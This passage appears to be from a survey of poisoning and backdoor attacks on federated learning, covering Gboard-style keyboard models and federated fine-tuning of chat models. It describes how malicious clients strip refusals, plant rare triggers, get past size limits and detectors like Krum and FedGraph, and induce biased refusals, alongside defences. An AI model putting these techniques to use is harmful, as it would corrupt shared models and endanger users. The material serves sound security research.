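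In a second test, one honest participant had 588 photographs of planes from WOW, an airline missing from everyone else's data. Krum rejected both the attacker and this participant, and the finished model was poor at recognizing WOW's planes. Plain averaging let the model learn them, but it also let the attacker add the backdoor. Adding noise caused a similar problem, reducing accuracy on the Southwest planes more than on planes in general.

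For a keyboard, this would mean worse suggestions for people whose language differs from the majority's. It would also defeat part of the purpose of training on people's own text.

### The conflict with secure aggregation

With secure aggregation, the server in the example would see only the total, 20.1. It could not find the median, drop the largest value, or run Krum, which needs the distance between every pair of updates. Noise still works, because the server can add it to the total. The server has to rely on each phone's app to limit the size of updates, as in Gboard.

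Cryptography can partly solve this. With a range proof, a phone can prove that its update is within the limit without revealing the update. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues noted in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) that doing this efficiently was still a research problem. *Armadillo* (2025), which presents a newer design for checking inputs under secure aggregation, describes a danger in one earlier protocol. The server in that protocol identifies misbehaving phones round by round, so a dishonest server could falsely accuse an honest phone and compromise its privacy. The server could attach evidence to each accusation, but this would require more communication.

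*End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) proposes a way to check the filtering as well. Phones publish cryptographic commitments to their updates. The server measures how well each update's direction agrees with the others, excludes those below a threshold and averages the rest. It then publishes a proof that it followed these steps. An outsider can check the proof without learning the contents of any update or how many the server rejected. The server presumably still has to handle the individual updates to compare them, so this protects against careless or biased filtering more than against an operator who wants to inspect the updates.

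Many systems don't face this conflict because they protect against neither threat. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists nine companies' federated learning platforms. Five do not offer secure aggregation, and seven list no protection against poisoning. The trusted hardware in Gboard's newer system could in principle run a median or Krum without anyone seeing the updates, though either rule would still discard unusual updates from honest users.

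### How likely is a successful attack?

Sun and colleagues, most of them at Google, doubted that the attack would work under realistic conditions. They trained a model to read digits written by 3,383 people, with 30 people in each round. The attacker wanted the model to read 7s in certain people's handwriting as 1s. Without a defence, the backdoor was less reliable when attackers made up less than 1 percent of participants. Even with an attacker in every round, limiting the size of each update to 3 stopped the attack with almost no loss of accuracy. In most rounds, nine out of ten honest updates were smaller than 2, so the limit rarely affected them. A limit of 5 was too loose by itself, but adding a little noise helped.

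Sun and colleagues also let honest participants have correctly labelled examples of the targeted digits. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had removed such examples from the honest data in their image experiments, which made the backdoor last longer. Sun and colleagues' assumption seems right for a sentence that many people type, but it may not be for a rare one.

The defences appear to be weaker on text. Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro (2020), in *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning*, tried three backdoors on Reddit comments. The backdoors still succeeded about 60 to 70 percent of the time with a size limit of 10, and 43 to 55 percent of the time with enough noise on each phone to provide differential privacy. Limits for different models are not directly comparable, so a tighter limit might have worked better.

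Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of whom work at Google, argue that researchers assume too many attackers. Some papers let the attacker control 25 percent of participants, which for Gboard would mean 250 million phones. They consider at most 0.1 percent realistic for data poisoning and 0.01 percent for model poisoning, since model poisoning requires breaking into each phone. An attacker could buy phones for about $25 each and unlock them, or take over a popular app. The attacker would then have to evade Android's abuse detection and keep up with changes to Google's training code. Anyone able to do all that, they argue, could make money more directly by stealing passwords or committing bank fraud. This argument is weaker for an attacker who wants political influence.

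At these shares, plain averaging held up fairly well in Shejwalkar and colleagues' experiments. On the photographs, model poisoning by 0.01 percent of participants reduced accuracy from 86.6 to 82.9 percent. The server picks so few phones at a time that many rounds contain no attacker. With a size limit, even 1 percent of participants reduced accuracy by less than 1 point in most settings. But these experiments studied attackers who want to make the whole model worse. An attacker who plants a backdoor wants accuracy to stay the same, so the results do not show that a size limit stops backdoors.

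Gboard trains a separate model for each language and region. Models for small languages are also much cheaper to target, because the same percentage means fewer phones. For a billion phones, 0.01 percent is 100,000, which would cost $2.5 million at $25 each. For European Portuguese, with its roughly 830,000 phones, 0.01 percent is 83 phones, or about $2,000.

Under Gboard's settings, a single phone could probably do little. With the British English settings, one phone can move the average by a length of at most 0.0008, while the noise on each weight is about 0.005. About seven compromised phones would have to push in the same direction in the same round to match the noise. Repeated pushes can still add up over many rounds, and the calculation assumes that every phone applies the limit.

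### Why rare inputs stay exposed

Wang and colleagues replied to Sun and colleagues with backdoors on inputs that honest participants almost never have. They call a set of examples $p$-edge-case if each example $x$ has probability $P(x) \le p$ for some small $p$. Besides the Southwest planes, they used positive tweets about the film director Yorgos Lanthimos, which they labelled negative, and sentences about Athens, which they completed with derogatory words.

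To get past a size limit, Wang and colleagues' attacker trained as usual but kept pulling the weights back to within the permitted distance of the shared model. With careful tuning, this beat every defence they tried, including size limits, Krum, Multi-Krum and weak noise, though they do not claim it would beat every possible defence. The attacker needed to control 0.5 to 1 percent of participants. The backdoors grew weaker when honest participants also had the rare examples with correct labels, but remained fairly strong even when honest participants had half of those examples.

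Wang and colleagues also proved that such backdoors are hard to rule out. Many neural networks make mistakes when someone changes an input very slightly. Under a technical condition on one of the network's layers, a small change to that layer's weights can produce the same mistakes on the attacker's inputs without changing the results on a given set of normal inputs. Checking a network for such a backdoor is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in all cases. These theorems concern the worst case and do not show that an attacker with a few phones can produce those weights.

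Rare triggers last in language models because honest phones hardly ever see them. *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling* (Yoo and Kwak, 2022) used meaningless strings such as "cf" and "mn" as triggers, and the attacker changed only the weights that represent these strings. Honest phones send changes of nearly zero for those weights, so averaging shrinks the attacker's change but does not reverse it.

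Yoo and Kwak tested this with a language model that sorts texts into categories. On film-review sentences, attackers who made up 0.1 percent of participants reached a success rate of over 90 percent. The simulation had 100 participants, so they represented this share with one attacker who took part once every 100 rounds. On a harder task, sorting news posts into 20 topics, attackers needed to make up closer to 1 percent of participants. Size limits and noise weakened the backdoors but did not remove them.

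### What newer tests add

Researchers had tested attacks under such different conditions that their results were hard to compare. Dao and colleagues' benchmark runs many attacks and defences under the same conditions. It includes the same 83,293 Reddit users and nearly the same sentence, "pasta from Astoria tastes delicious". After a 200-round attack, the backdoor worked more than 95 percent of the time, and it still did 200 rounds later. But attackers controlled 10 percent of participants, which Dao and colleagues admit may not be realistic.

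The comparison of defences used images. In one test, the attackers enlarged their updates and sent them all in a single round. In the others, they sent updates of normal size whenever the server selected them. The figures are success rates in percent on the photograph task, where the attackers again controlled 10 percent of participants.

| Server's rule | One round, enlarged updates | Repeated, fixed trigger | Repeated, optimized trigger |
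|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 99.4 | 58.2 | 100 |
| Size limit | 0.0 | 48.9 | 100 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.8 | 82.6 | 100 |
| Median | 49.8 | 59.5 | 100 |
| Krum | 75.8 | 5.1 | 100 |

A size limit therefore stops the original 2018 attack but does little against patient attackers who control this many phones. Krum performed well against the patient attack with a fixed trigger but badly against the enlarged updates, because several enlarged updates in the same round lay close to one another. None of the rules in the table stopped the optimized triggers, which attackers design by computer so that the model tends to classify them as the target category. One such trigger fooled the model up to 60 percent of the time before any poisoning, so part of these triggers' success has nothing to do with federated learning. The tests also assume that the server can see each individual update, which secure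 aggregation prevents.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues repeated well-known attacks with random selection of participants and with phones that differ in speed, connection and data. Several attacks that had looked consistently strong became unreliable or visibly damaged the model's normal accuracy. They also calculated that under common assumptions, where the server picks 10 of 100 participants per round, an attacker who wants a 99 percent chance of having at least four compromised participants in a round has to control 71 of the 100. This makes attacks that need several participants at once less realistic, but the 2018 attack needs only one. A single compromised participant out of 100 has a better than 90 percent chance of being selected within 22 rounds.

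Some published claims also rest on unfair comparisons. Several papers had reported that a backdoor grows stronger if each attacker plants a different piece of the trigger. In *SoK*, Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026) point out that these papers compared several attackers who split the trigger with a single attacker who used all of it. They tested the effects of adding attackers and splitting the trigger separately, in 875 simulated training runs on images. Adding attackers raised the success rate by 7.5 to 83.4 points on average, depending on the set-up. Splitting the trigger without changing the number of attackers changed it by between −16.5 and +18.5 points. In one setting, a single attacker who took part four times did almost as well as four attackers.

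The number of poisoned updates that reach the server therefore matters more than the share of phones an attacker controls. Yet most of the 19 studies that Lian and colleagues reviewed report only the share. Twelve also did not test whether the backdoor survives after the attack stops.

The evidence suggests that a keyboard with enforced limits on update size, added noise and thousands of phones per round is fairly safe from a lone attacker who sends one enlarged update. The evidence is less reassuring for rare phrases, languages with few users, and systems where a tampered app can ignore the size limit.

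Robust aggregation also depends on most participants having clean data. *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (2026) examines language models trained to follow instructions when small amounts of poisoned text are spread over many participants. Krum and a filter for unusual frequency patterns in the updates kept the backdoor's success rate near zero when fewer than half of the participants held such text. Both failed above half, because the affected updates had become the normal ones. This could happen without anyone breaking into a phone, for example if many people trained on the same contaminated text from the web.

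## Federated training of chat models: participants who remove the refusals

The attacks on keyboard models plant a word or a phrase. An attack on a chat model can do more damage, because it can undo the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests. In *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning*, Ye, Chai and colleagues (2025) found that a few participants could stop a shared chat model from refusing such requests. The attackers ran the normal training on their own devices, but on unsafe answers. They did not need to tamper with the training software or enlarge their updates.

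### Three attackers among ten clients

The experiment used instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on pairs of requests and answers. It started from the base version of Meta's Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, which Meta had not yet trained to act as an assistant. Ten clients trained a shared LoRA adapter for 100 rounds. In each round, the server picked three clients at random, and each trained for ten steps on its own 500 examples.

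The seven honest clients had examples from LMSYS-Chat or WildChat, two public collections of real conversations with chatbots. The three attackers had only harmful requests paired with compliant answers, which came from either BeaverTails, a public dataset for safety research, or another language model.

Ye and colleagues then sent the shared model harmful requests from a standard test set and used a classifier to judge whether the responses were safe. They report the share of safe responses, so higher is better, unlike with the attack success rate. With LMSYS-Chat as the honest data, the share fell from 66 percent without attackers to 26 percent when the attackers used BeaverTails and 11 percent when they used the generated answers. With WildChat, it fell from 43 percent to 12 and 6 percent, respectively. The abstract gives a 70 percent reduction, but the largest fall is 55 percentage points.

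The model was about as helpful with the attack as without it. In the case where safety fell most, it scored 4.19 out of 10 on a test of general helpfulness either way, so an operator who tested only for helpfulness would not have noticed the attack.

Fewer attackers also reduced safety. A cruder safety measure, the share of responses with typical refusal phrases, fell from 79 to 55 percent with one attacker among ten clients and to 36 percent with two. Having more clients did not help when the share of attackers stayed the same. With 30 attackers among 100 clients, the classifier's score fell from 55 to 9 percent.

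Since the starting model had not learned to refuse, these attackers prevented refusals rather than removing them. *FedGraph* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) includes a test in which four of ten clients attacked Llama-2-7B-Chat, which Meta had already trained to refuse. The attackers tried to plant a backdoor that would make the model comply with harmful requests only when they contained a trigger. With plain averaging, the model complied with 43 to 57 percent of harmful requests that contained the trigger and 40 to 47 percent of those that did not, so the attack's main effect was to remove refusals regardless of the trigger.

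### Why the updates resemble honest ones

Attackers who remove a chat model's refusals push its weights in mostly the same direction as honest participants do. An honest participant trains the model to give a direct, detailed answer to a question about making a sandwich, and an attacker trains it to answer a dangerous question the same way. Both teach the model to follow instructions, and they conflict only over harmful requests, which make up a small part of what people ask. In the earlier experiments with photographs, by contrast, an attacker who labelled planes as trucks pushed the weights in the opposite direction from honest participants with similar photographs.

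Suppose an update consisted of two numbers. The first is how strongly it trains the model to follow instructions, and the second is how strongly it trains the model to refuse harmful requests. An honest client sends $u = (10, 1)$ and an attacker sends $v = (10, -1)$. Cosine similarity, a common measure of whether two updates point the same way, is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones:

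$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert} = \frac{100 - 1}{101} \approx 0.98$$

The two updates are also equally long, so a size limit would affect both equally. With seven honest clients and three attackers, the average is (10, 0.4). The attackers leave the training to follow instructions unchanged but cut the training to refuse to less than half its intended strength.

Attackers are harder to spot in practice because real updates contain millions of numbers and honest clients differ in topic and style. Ye and colleagues compared the updates of ten clients who used five different datasets, two of them unsafe. The attackers' updates did not form a separate group, and the defence Krum gave zero weight to two honest clients. Across the four combinations of honest and unsafe data, six older defences, including medians, trimmed means and Krum, raised the classifier's safety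 score by at most 5.4 points. One defence gained 15 points on the count of refusal phrases, but the model still scored far below its level without attackers.

However, how well the attackers blend in depends on the model. In *Safe-FedLLM*, Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026) repeated the attack on newer models with three attackers among ten clients. On Llama-3.1-8B, the older defences again achieved little, and the best one raised the share of safe responses from 15 to 21 percent. On Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, DnC, a defence that removes the updates that stand out most along the main direction of disagreement, raised the share from 44 to 67 percent, compared with 96 percent without attackers. So the older defences can detect some of these updates, but not reliably enough to protect the model.

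### Retraining after aggregation

Ye and colleagues propose a remedy that does not require finding the attackers. The server pools the updates as usual, then fine-tunes the pooled adapter for 500 steps on 1,000 examples of its own. These pair ordinary requests with helpful answers and harmful requests with safe ones. The researchers compared three sources for the examples: existing datasets, another language model, and the damaged model itself, prompted with a reminder that the request was unsafe. The figures are the percentage of responses that the classifier labeled safe.

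| Honest data / unsafe data | No attack | Attack | Best older defence | Existing data | Written by another model | Written by the damaged model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat / BeaverTails | 66.2 | 26.0 | 27.9 | 44.2 | 84.2 | 72.9 |
| LMSYS-Chat / generated | 66.2 | 11.4 | 16.7 | 34.3 | 83.1 | 72.7 |
| WildChat / BeaverTails | 43.3 | 12.3 | 14.0 | 17.5 | 82.1 | 57.7 |
| WildChat / generated | 43.3 | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.3 | 72.5 | 62.1 |

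Examples from another model made the attacked model safer than the one trained without attackers, so part of the gain came from additional safety training rather than from repairing the attack's damage. Examples the model wrote itself also helped when nobody attacked, raising the WildChat score from 43 to 70 percent. Helpfulness fell by at most 0.3 points with the other model's examples and 0.4 points with the model's own.

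Filtering the updates before retraining added little. When Ye and colleagues used each of the older defences and then retrained the model, 82 to 88 percent of its responses were safe, compared with 84 percent when they retrained it after plain averaging.

This remedy works with secure aggregation, because the server needs only the pooled model. Attackers gain nothing by disguising their updates, since nobody inspects them. But they could try to plant behaviour that the server's examples do not cover, such as compliance on a rare trigger. The experiments did not test this or measure how often the retrained model refuses harmless requests. The server also retrained only once, after the last round. In a product that keeps learning, the operator would have to retrain and test before every release, because attackers could keep sending updates.

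### A classifier for adapter updates

In the example with two numbers, the updates had a similarity of 0.98, but the attacker and the honest client could always be distinguished by the sign of the second number. A detector that has learned which parts of an update to check can therefore identify attackers that a general comparison misses. Tao and colleagues trained such a detector.

Before the federated training starts, they simulate clients, half of them malicious, and record how each one changes part of the adapter in the model's first layer. They scale every recorded change to length 1, so that only its direction matters. They then fit a logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of classifier:

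$$s = \sigma(a \cdot x + c)$$

$x$ is the scaled change, $a$ and $c$ are numbers learned from the labelled examples, and $\sigma$ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. A score of 0.8 or more counts as malicious. During the real training, the server converts the scores into a trust factor for each client and multiplies the client's usual weight in the average by that factor. If the clients in a round look malicious on average, the server skips the round.

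The method has three versions. The first scores the change after every training step on the client, and the second scores only the final update. In the third, each client also trains a second, "shadow" adapter that the server uses only for detection and never adds to the shared model. In a test on Llama-3.1-8B, three of the ten clients were attackers, the honest data came from LMSYS-Chat and the unsafe data came from BeaverTails. The three versions raised the share of safe responses from 15 percent to 76, 66 and 77 percent, respectively, compared with 76 percent for the model trained without attackers. The shadow version still reached 75 percent when half of the clients were attackers. It detected more than 99 percent of malicious updates and flagged fewer than 1 percent of honest ones.

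These results show that the updates can be told apart. But the detector had a considerable advantage, because its training examples came from the same datasets the attackers used, though from different entries. It also requires all clients to start from the same random adapter weights, and Tao and colleagues warn that a detector trained for one base model may work poorly on another.

The experiments did not include attackers who know about the detector. The detector becomes less precise as the shared model changes, so the first two versions stop updating each client's trust factor after round 20. A client that behaves honestly until then would presumably keep its high trust factor. The shadow version avoids this problem, but the client trains the shadow adapter on its own device, and the design does not seem to force an attacker to use the same data for the shadow adapter as for the real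 one.

None of the three versions works with secure aggregation, because the server needs each client's individual update. The shadow version also doubled the memory needed for training, from 20.6 to 41.2 gigabytes, which would be a serious obstacle on a phone.

### Updates that agree too much

FedGraph requires no examples of past attacks. Chen and colleagues observed that attackers with the same goal send updates that resemble one another, while honest clients with different data send more varied ones. The server therefore treats unusual agreement as a warning sign. It proceeds in four steps:

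1. It computes the cosine similarity of every pair of updates and links two clients if the similarity exceeds 0.8.
2. It describes each client by three numbers: how many links the client has, how often the client lies on the shortest path between two others, and how close the client is to everyone else in the network of links.
3. It looks for a group of clients with similar descriptions that makes up more than half of the total.
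4. It leaves out the clients outside that group and averages the rest.

In one round the researchers describe, each of the four attackers was linked to the other three, while the six honest clients had no links. The honest clients therefore had identical descriptions and formed the majority group, so the server discarded the attackers' updates.

The tests covered three models, five types of backdoor and four goals, usually with four attackers among ten clients. In the attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat's refusals, FedGraph cut the success rate with the trigger from 43–57 percent to 1–21 percent. Without the trigger, it fell to 1 percent or less. Several tests ended with attack success between 15 and 34 percent, although according to the abstract FedGraph consistently keeps it below 10 percent. Attacks that made the model misjudge the tone of film reviews still succeeded about 40 percent of the time,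 though the defended model made about as many mistakes without the trigger.

The reported detection accuracy of 95.5 percent is the share of malicious updates that the server removed, averaged over five backdoors that were all meant to make one model give hostile replies. In the same tests, the server wrongly removed 2.33 percent of honest updates. When clients' data differed much more from one another, it removed 85 percent of malicious updates and 5 percent of honest ones.

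A lone attacker is harder to catch because no other client sends similar updates. In the round described above, an attacker without accomplices would have had no links, just like the honest clients. FedGraph removed a lone attacker's updates only 30 to 40 percent of the time. Chen and colleagues reply that attackers face a trade-off, since a lone attacker's backdoor worked only about 10 percent of the time even with plain averaging. That may be true of backdoors, but in the experiment by Ye and colleagues, a single attacker among ten clients cut refusals by 24 points.

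The argument about adaptive attackers is based on tests with fewer attackers or less poisoned data. The researchers did not test attackers who deliberately vary their examples to make their updates look less alike. This matters because Ye and colleagues found no such grouping among attackers who used varied unsafe answers. The updates in the researchers' tests were probably so similar because every attacker taught the model one fixed response to one fixed trigger.

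FedGraph again requires the server to see each update, so it does not work with ordinary secure aggregation. Like Krum, it compares every pair of updates, which becomes slow with thousands of phones.

### Honest clients with poisoned data

Comparing updates does not help when most clients hold poisoned examples, as can happen when honest organisations unknowingly collect them from their users. *ProtegoFed* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) therefore filters the training examples on each client before federated training begins.

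The main tests had 25 honest clients, and outsiders had poisoned 10 percent of each client's examples. A trigger in the question made the model add a link to a malicious website to its answer. On one set of questions from the web, a simple trigger worked 98 percent of the time without a defence and 97 percent of the time with the Krum defence. In a separate test, the backdoor began to appear when about 2 percent of the examples were poisoned.

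ProtegoFed filters training examples by how each would change the model. The client computes a gradient for each example and converts it into frequency components, as image compression does. Poisoned examples tend to stand out because they all train the model to give the same response to many different questions. The client then groups its examples and sends the server the average, or centroid, of the largest group. The server finds the largest group among these centroids, averages it and sends the result back. Each client regroups its examples and keeps only those in the same group as the server's average.

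The exchange with the server helps clients whose own data are mostly poisoned. In one test with two different attacks, 60 percent of the clients had 70 percent of their examples poisoned. Clients working alone found 11 percent of the poisoned examples, but with the server's average they found 99 percent. In the main tests they found between 92 and 100 percent, and the backdoor's success rate fell to zero in all 16 combinations of dataset and attack. On clean data, the filter reduced accuracy by less than 1 point. The filter stops working if poisoned examples dominate on every client.

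This method is partly compatible with secure aggregation. The server needs to see each client's centroid once, but later training updates could stay hidden. A centroid reveals less than individual gradients, but it is an average of gradients computed from private text, so it may still reveal something about that text.

One of the four attacks used a biblical writing style as its trigger instead of particular words, and the filter still found nearly all of those examples. But the attackers in these tests could only supply data. A malicious client could skip the filter, so Zhao and colleagues recommend combining it with defences against malicious clients. They also tested only backdoors with one fixed response. Unsafe answers to many different questions don't share a response, so the filter might miss the kind of data that removes refusals. Running the filter once also doesn't protect a model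 that later trains on new data.

### Poisoning that makes a model refuse

An attacker can also make a model refuse too much. Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh (2025), in *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, trained models to refuse harmless questions about a chosen group or topic while answering everything else. Their targets were men, the US Democratic Party, gamers and lawyers.

They first tested this in centralized training with 10,000 examples. When 12 percent of the examples taught the targeted refusals, four models refused on average 88 to 91 percent of questions about the targets, but only around 2 percent of other harmless questions. When only 2 percent of the examples taught these refusals, Llama-2-7B still refused 68 percent of questions about the targets.

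To measure the resulting bias, Al Mamun and colleagues used the difference in how often two groups get a positive outcome:

$$\Delta DP = \left|\Pr(\text{positive} \mid \text{group A}) - \Pr(\text{positive} \mid \text{group B})\right|$$

If a system answers 90 percent of one group's questions and 60 percent of another's, the difference in answer rates is 30 points. Poisoning 1 percent of a medical chatbot's data produced a 23-point difference between patients of a targeted ethnicity and other patients. An attack targeting graduates of one university produced a 27-point difference in a system that screened job applications.

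In federated training, one malicious client was enough to make an aligned model refuse requests on new topics. Neither Multi-Krum nor several newer methods for finding unusual updates stopped the attack. Al Mamun and colleagues explain that an aligned model can already refuse, so the attacker needs to change the weights only slightly. Filters that scan the model's output for harmful text do not help either, because a polite refusal contains none.

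The usual safety test would also miss this attack because it counts only how many harmful requests a model answers. A model that wrongly refuses questions about lawyers can still get a perfect score. Retraining on refusals would not obviously fix the bias, since the model needs examples of helpful answers about the targeted group. An operator could look for the bias by asking pairs of questions that differ only in the group they mention, but would have to guess which groups to test. FedGraph mostly blocked a related attack, in which a trigger made the model refuse, but it was tested against four attackers who resembled one another.

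### A dishonest server

All these defences rely on an honest server. Secure aggregation does not limit what the operator does with the pooled model, and retraining after aggregation even gives the operator final control over the model's values. In the experiments by Ye and colleagues, 500 training steps raised the share of safe responses from 26 to 84 percent. A dishonest operator, or an intruder with the same access, could presumably lower it with a similar amount of work. The operator could also send an altered model to selected users only.

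Clients would receive a new set of weights in either case, and could tell the difference only by testing the model. The proofs of correct aggregation described in the previous section cover the filtering and averaging of updates, but not the retraining that follows. To protect users against the operator, a proof would also have to cover the retraining and its data. A public record of each released version would at least let users check that they had received the same model as everyone else.

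### From ten clients to millions of phones

The setup in these experiments is closer to a group of hospitals or companies than to a phone network. Chen and colleagues expect federated training of language models to involve a few dozen to a few hundred institutional clients with powerful hardware. In a group of ten hospitals, one compromised member makes up 10 percent of the clients, the same share as in the smallest attack that Ye and colleagues tested. The members might also agree to let the server see their individual updates, which would make detection possible.

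On phones, an attacker share of 10 percent is far above the 0.1 percent that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for data poisoning. In a Gboard round with 6,500 phones, 0.1 percent would be six or seven attackers. In the example with two numbers, that share would reduce the refusal part of the average only from 1 to 0.998.

This calculation assumes that updates from honest phones train the model to refuse. Everyday messages contain few examples of an assistant declining harmful requests, so those updates may do little to counteract the attackers. A small push from a few attackers could then add up over many rounds, as it can with rare triggers. None of these experiments tested the removal of refusals with so few attackers, but Al Mamun and colleagues report that 0.1 percent of the data can be enough to induce refusals in centralized training if the target is narrow.

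Having more participants also makes some defences more practical. Chen and colleagues found that adding the noise needed for differential privacy stopped every backdoor they tried, but with ten clients it made the model produce gibberish. The same noise spread over 6,500 phones would be 650 times weaker in the average. It is unknown whether it would still stop an attack on refusals, because the attackers' share and the noise would both be smaller.

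Phones may soon be able to take part in federated training of chat models. A client in the experiment by Ye and colleagues processed at most about 82,000 tokens per round. At the speed that Geyko and colleagues measured on an iPhone 17 Pro with a 3-billion-weight model, this would take about 14 minutes and use about 6 percent of a battery charge. The adapters in these experiments have between 3 and 17 million weights, close to the size of the models that Gboard already trains.

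Gboard's trusted hardware could run these detectors. It receives training examples instead of weights, so it could also check the examples for unsafe answers before training on them. Without such hardware, an operator who uses secure aggregation can still test the pooled model's refusals and retrain it before release. Refusals can weaken even when every participant is honest, so the operator would need to do this anyway.

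## Harmless training data that weakens a model's refusals

Malicious clients in a federated system remove a chat model's refusals on purpose, but Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that training on ordinary, well-meant data can weaken them too. A model that learns on one person's phone would mostly see data of this kind, such as recipes, homework and film reviews.

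### Helpful answers to ordinary requests

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat, which had already been trained by their developers to refuse harmful requests. They used Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday requests with helpful answers, and the models went through each collection once. Before and after fine-tuning, the researchers sent the models 330 requests that broke the companies' usage policies, and GPT-4 rated the harm in each answer from 1 to 5. The figures are the percentage of answers that received the worst rating.

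| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5 | 31.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5 | 23.9 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3 | 16.1 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Dolly | 0.6 | 12.1 |

Deliberate attacks did far more damage than harmless data. Training on ten harmful examples, which cost less than 20 cents, raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 1.8 to 88.8 percent. But unlike an attacker, who knows the model's refusals are gone, someone who trains it on their own recipes has no reason to check.

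After fine-tuning, models answered requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning more often than other harmful requests, so a short test that skipped those topics would have understated the loss of refusals. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened refusals further. Mixing refusals into the Alpaca data helped only partly. With 250, 500 or 1,000 added safety examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo still gave the most harmful kind of answer about 20 percent of the time.

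Qi and colleagues offered two possible reasons why harmless data weakens refusals. The model might be forgetting its safety training, as it might forget any earlier training. Or the new data might make it more helpful at the expense of harmlessness.

### Mathematics, film reviews and code

Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, took the first view and tried remedies that continual-learning researchers had developed for forgetting in general. They safety-trained the base version of Llama-2-7B themselves, using 5,000 harmful requests paired with refusals and 5,000 harmless requests that sound harmful, paired with helpful answers.

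They then trained a LoRA adapter on harmless data for one of three new tasks: 5,000 school mathematics problems, 5,000 sentences from film reviews to label as positive or negative, or 10,000 Python programming tasks. After ordinary fine-tuning, the average attack success rate across three sets of harmful requests had risen to 66.0 percent for mathematics, 46.4 percent for code and 6.2 percent for film reviews.

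### Four remedies for forgetting

Elastic weight consolidation holds the important weights in place. It estimates how much each weight matters for the safety training and charges a penalty for moving it:

$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \sum_i \frac{\lambda}{2} F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^{\text{safe}})^2$$

$L_{\text{new}}$ is the error on the new task, $\theta_i$ is a weight, $\theta_i^{\text{safe}}$ is its value after safety training, and $F_i$ is its estimated importance. $\lambda$ sets the overall strength of the penalty. If $\lambda$ is 2 and two weights with importances of 10 and 0.1 each move by 0.5, their penalties are 2.5 and 0.025. Training therefore mostly changes the weights that matter little for safety, if there are enough of them.

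Learning without forgetting lets the weights move but keeps the model's internal reactions close to those of the safe model:

$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \beta\,\lVert h_\theta(x) - h_{\text{safe}}(x)\rVert^2$$

Here $h(x)$ is the list of numbers that the model's last layer produces for an input $x$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the method enforces the match. The inputs come from the user's own data, so this method doesn't have to store any safety examples.

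A-GEM, a form of gradient projection, does store some. At each training step it computes one gradient for the new task, $g_{\text{new}}$, and another for the stored safety examples, $g_{\text{safe}}$. If their product is negative, a step that helps with the new task would raise the error on the safety examples. The method then removes the conflicting part:

$$g_{\text{new}} \leftarrow g_{\text{new}} - \frac{g_{\text{new}} \cdot g_{\text{safe}}}{\lVert g_{\text{safe}}\rVert^2}\, g_{\text{safe}}$$

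With $g_{\text{new}} = (10, -1)$ and $g_{\text{safe}} = (0, 1)$, the dot product is −1 and the corrected gradient is (10, 0). The model still learns the task at full speed along the first direction and does not change along the second.

Dark experience replay stores safety examples together with the safe model's reaction to them. For each position in a stored answer it keeps the score, $z$, that the safe model gave to every possible next token. During later training, the model has to reproduce those scores:

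$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda\,\lVert f_\theta(x) - z\rVert^2$$

$f_\theta(x)$ is the current model's scores on the stored example. The safe model's scores contain more information than its answer alone because they also show how likely other words were under that model.

Alssum and colleagues tested the four methods on clean data and three of them on data in which 10 percent of the examples were harmful requests with compliant answers. These are the attack success rates in percent.

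| Method | Maths, clean | Films, clean | Code, clean | Maths, poisoned | Films, poisoned | Code, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0 | 6.2 | 46.4 | 76.7 | 78.3 | 86.9 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 44.8 | 1.6 | 8.7 | – | – | – |
| Learning without forgetting | 2.7 | 2.1 | 4.3 | 2.7 | 2.1 | 4.3 |
| A-GEM | 0.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 16.6 | 15.0 | 6.8 |
| Dark experience replay | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 5.9 | 1.7 |

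Elastic weight consolidation did worst. It left attack success at 44.8 percent after training on mathematics. It also hindered learning to code, where the model solved 8.5 percent of the test problems instead of 20.7 percent. The other three methods lowered scores on clean data by a few points at most. With replay, for instance, accuracy in mathematics was 22.0 percent instead of 24.8 percent.

A-GEM performed poorly on poisoned data, probably because the harmful examples and the stored refusals pull the model in opposite directions and the method only removes the direct conflict. For learning without forgetting, the paper reports the same attack success rates on clean and poisoned data for all three tasks. That would be a strange coincidence, so one set of figures may be a mistake. When a fifth of the mathematics data was harmful, the attack success rate jumped to 55.6 percent with learning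 without forgetting but stayed at 3.5 percent with replay. Even with 30 percent harmful data, replay held the rate to 4.8 percent.

A simpler method, which mixes stored refusals into the poisoned training data without using any scores, also did fairly well. It kept attack success between 5.8 and 7.2 percent.

### Replay can make a model too cautious

As a side effect, replay led to more refusals of safe requests that sound harmful than the other methods did. After the poisoned mathematics training, the model refused 14.4 percent of these requests with replay, compared with 1.3 percent after ordinary fine-tuning and 3.0 percent with learning without forgetting. But the model with ordinary fine-tuning also answered three quarters of the harmful requests, so its 1.3 percent is a poor benchmark. A more useful one is how often the model refused safe requests before it learned the new task.

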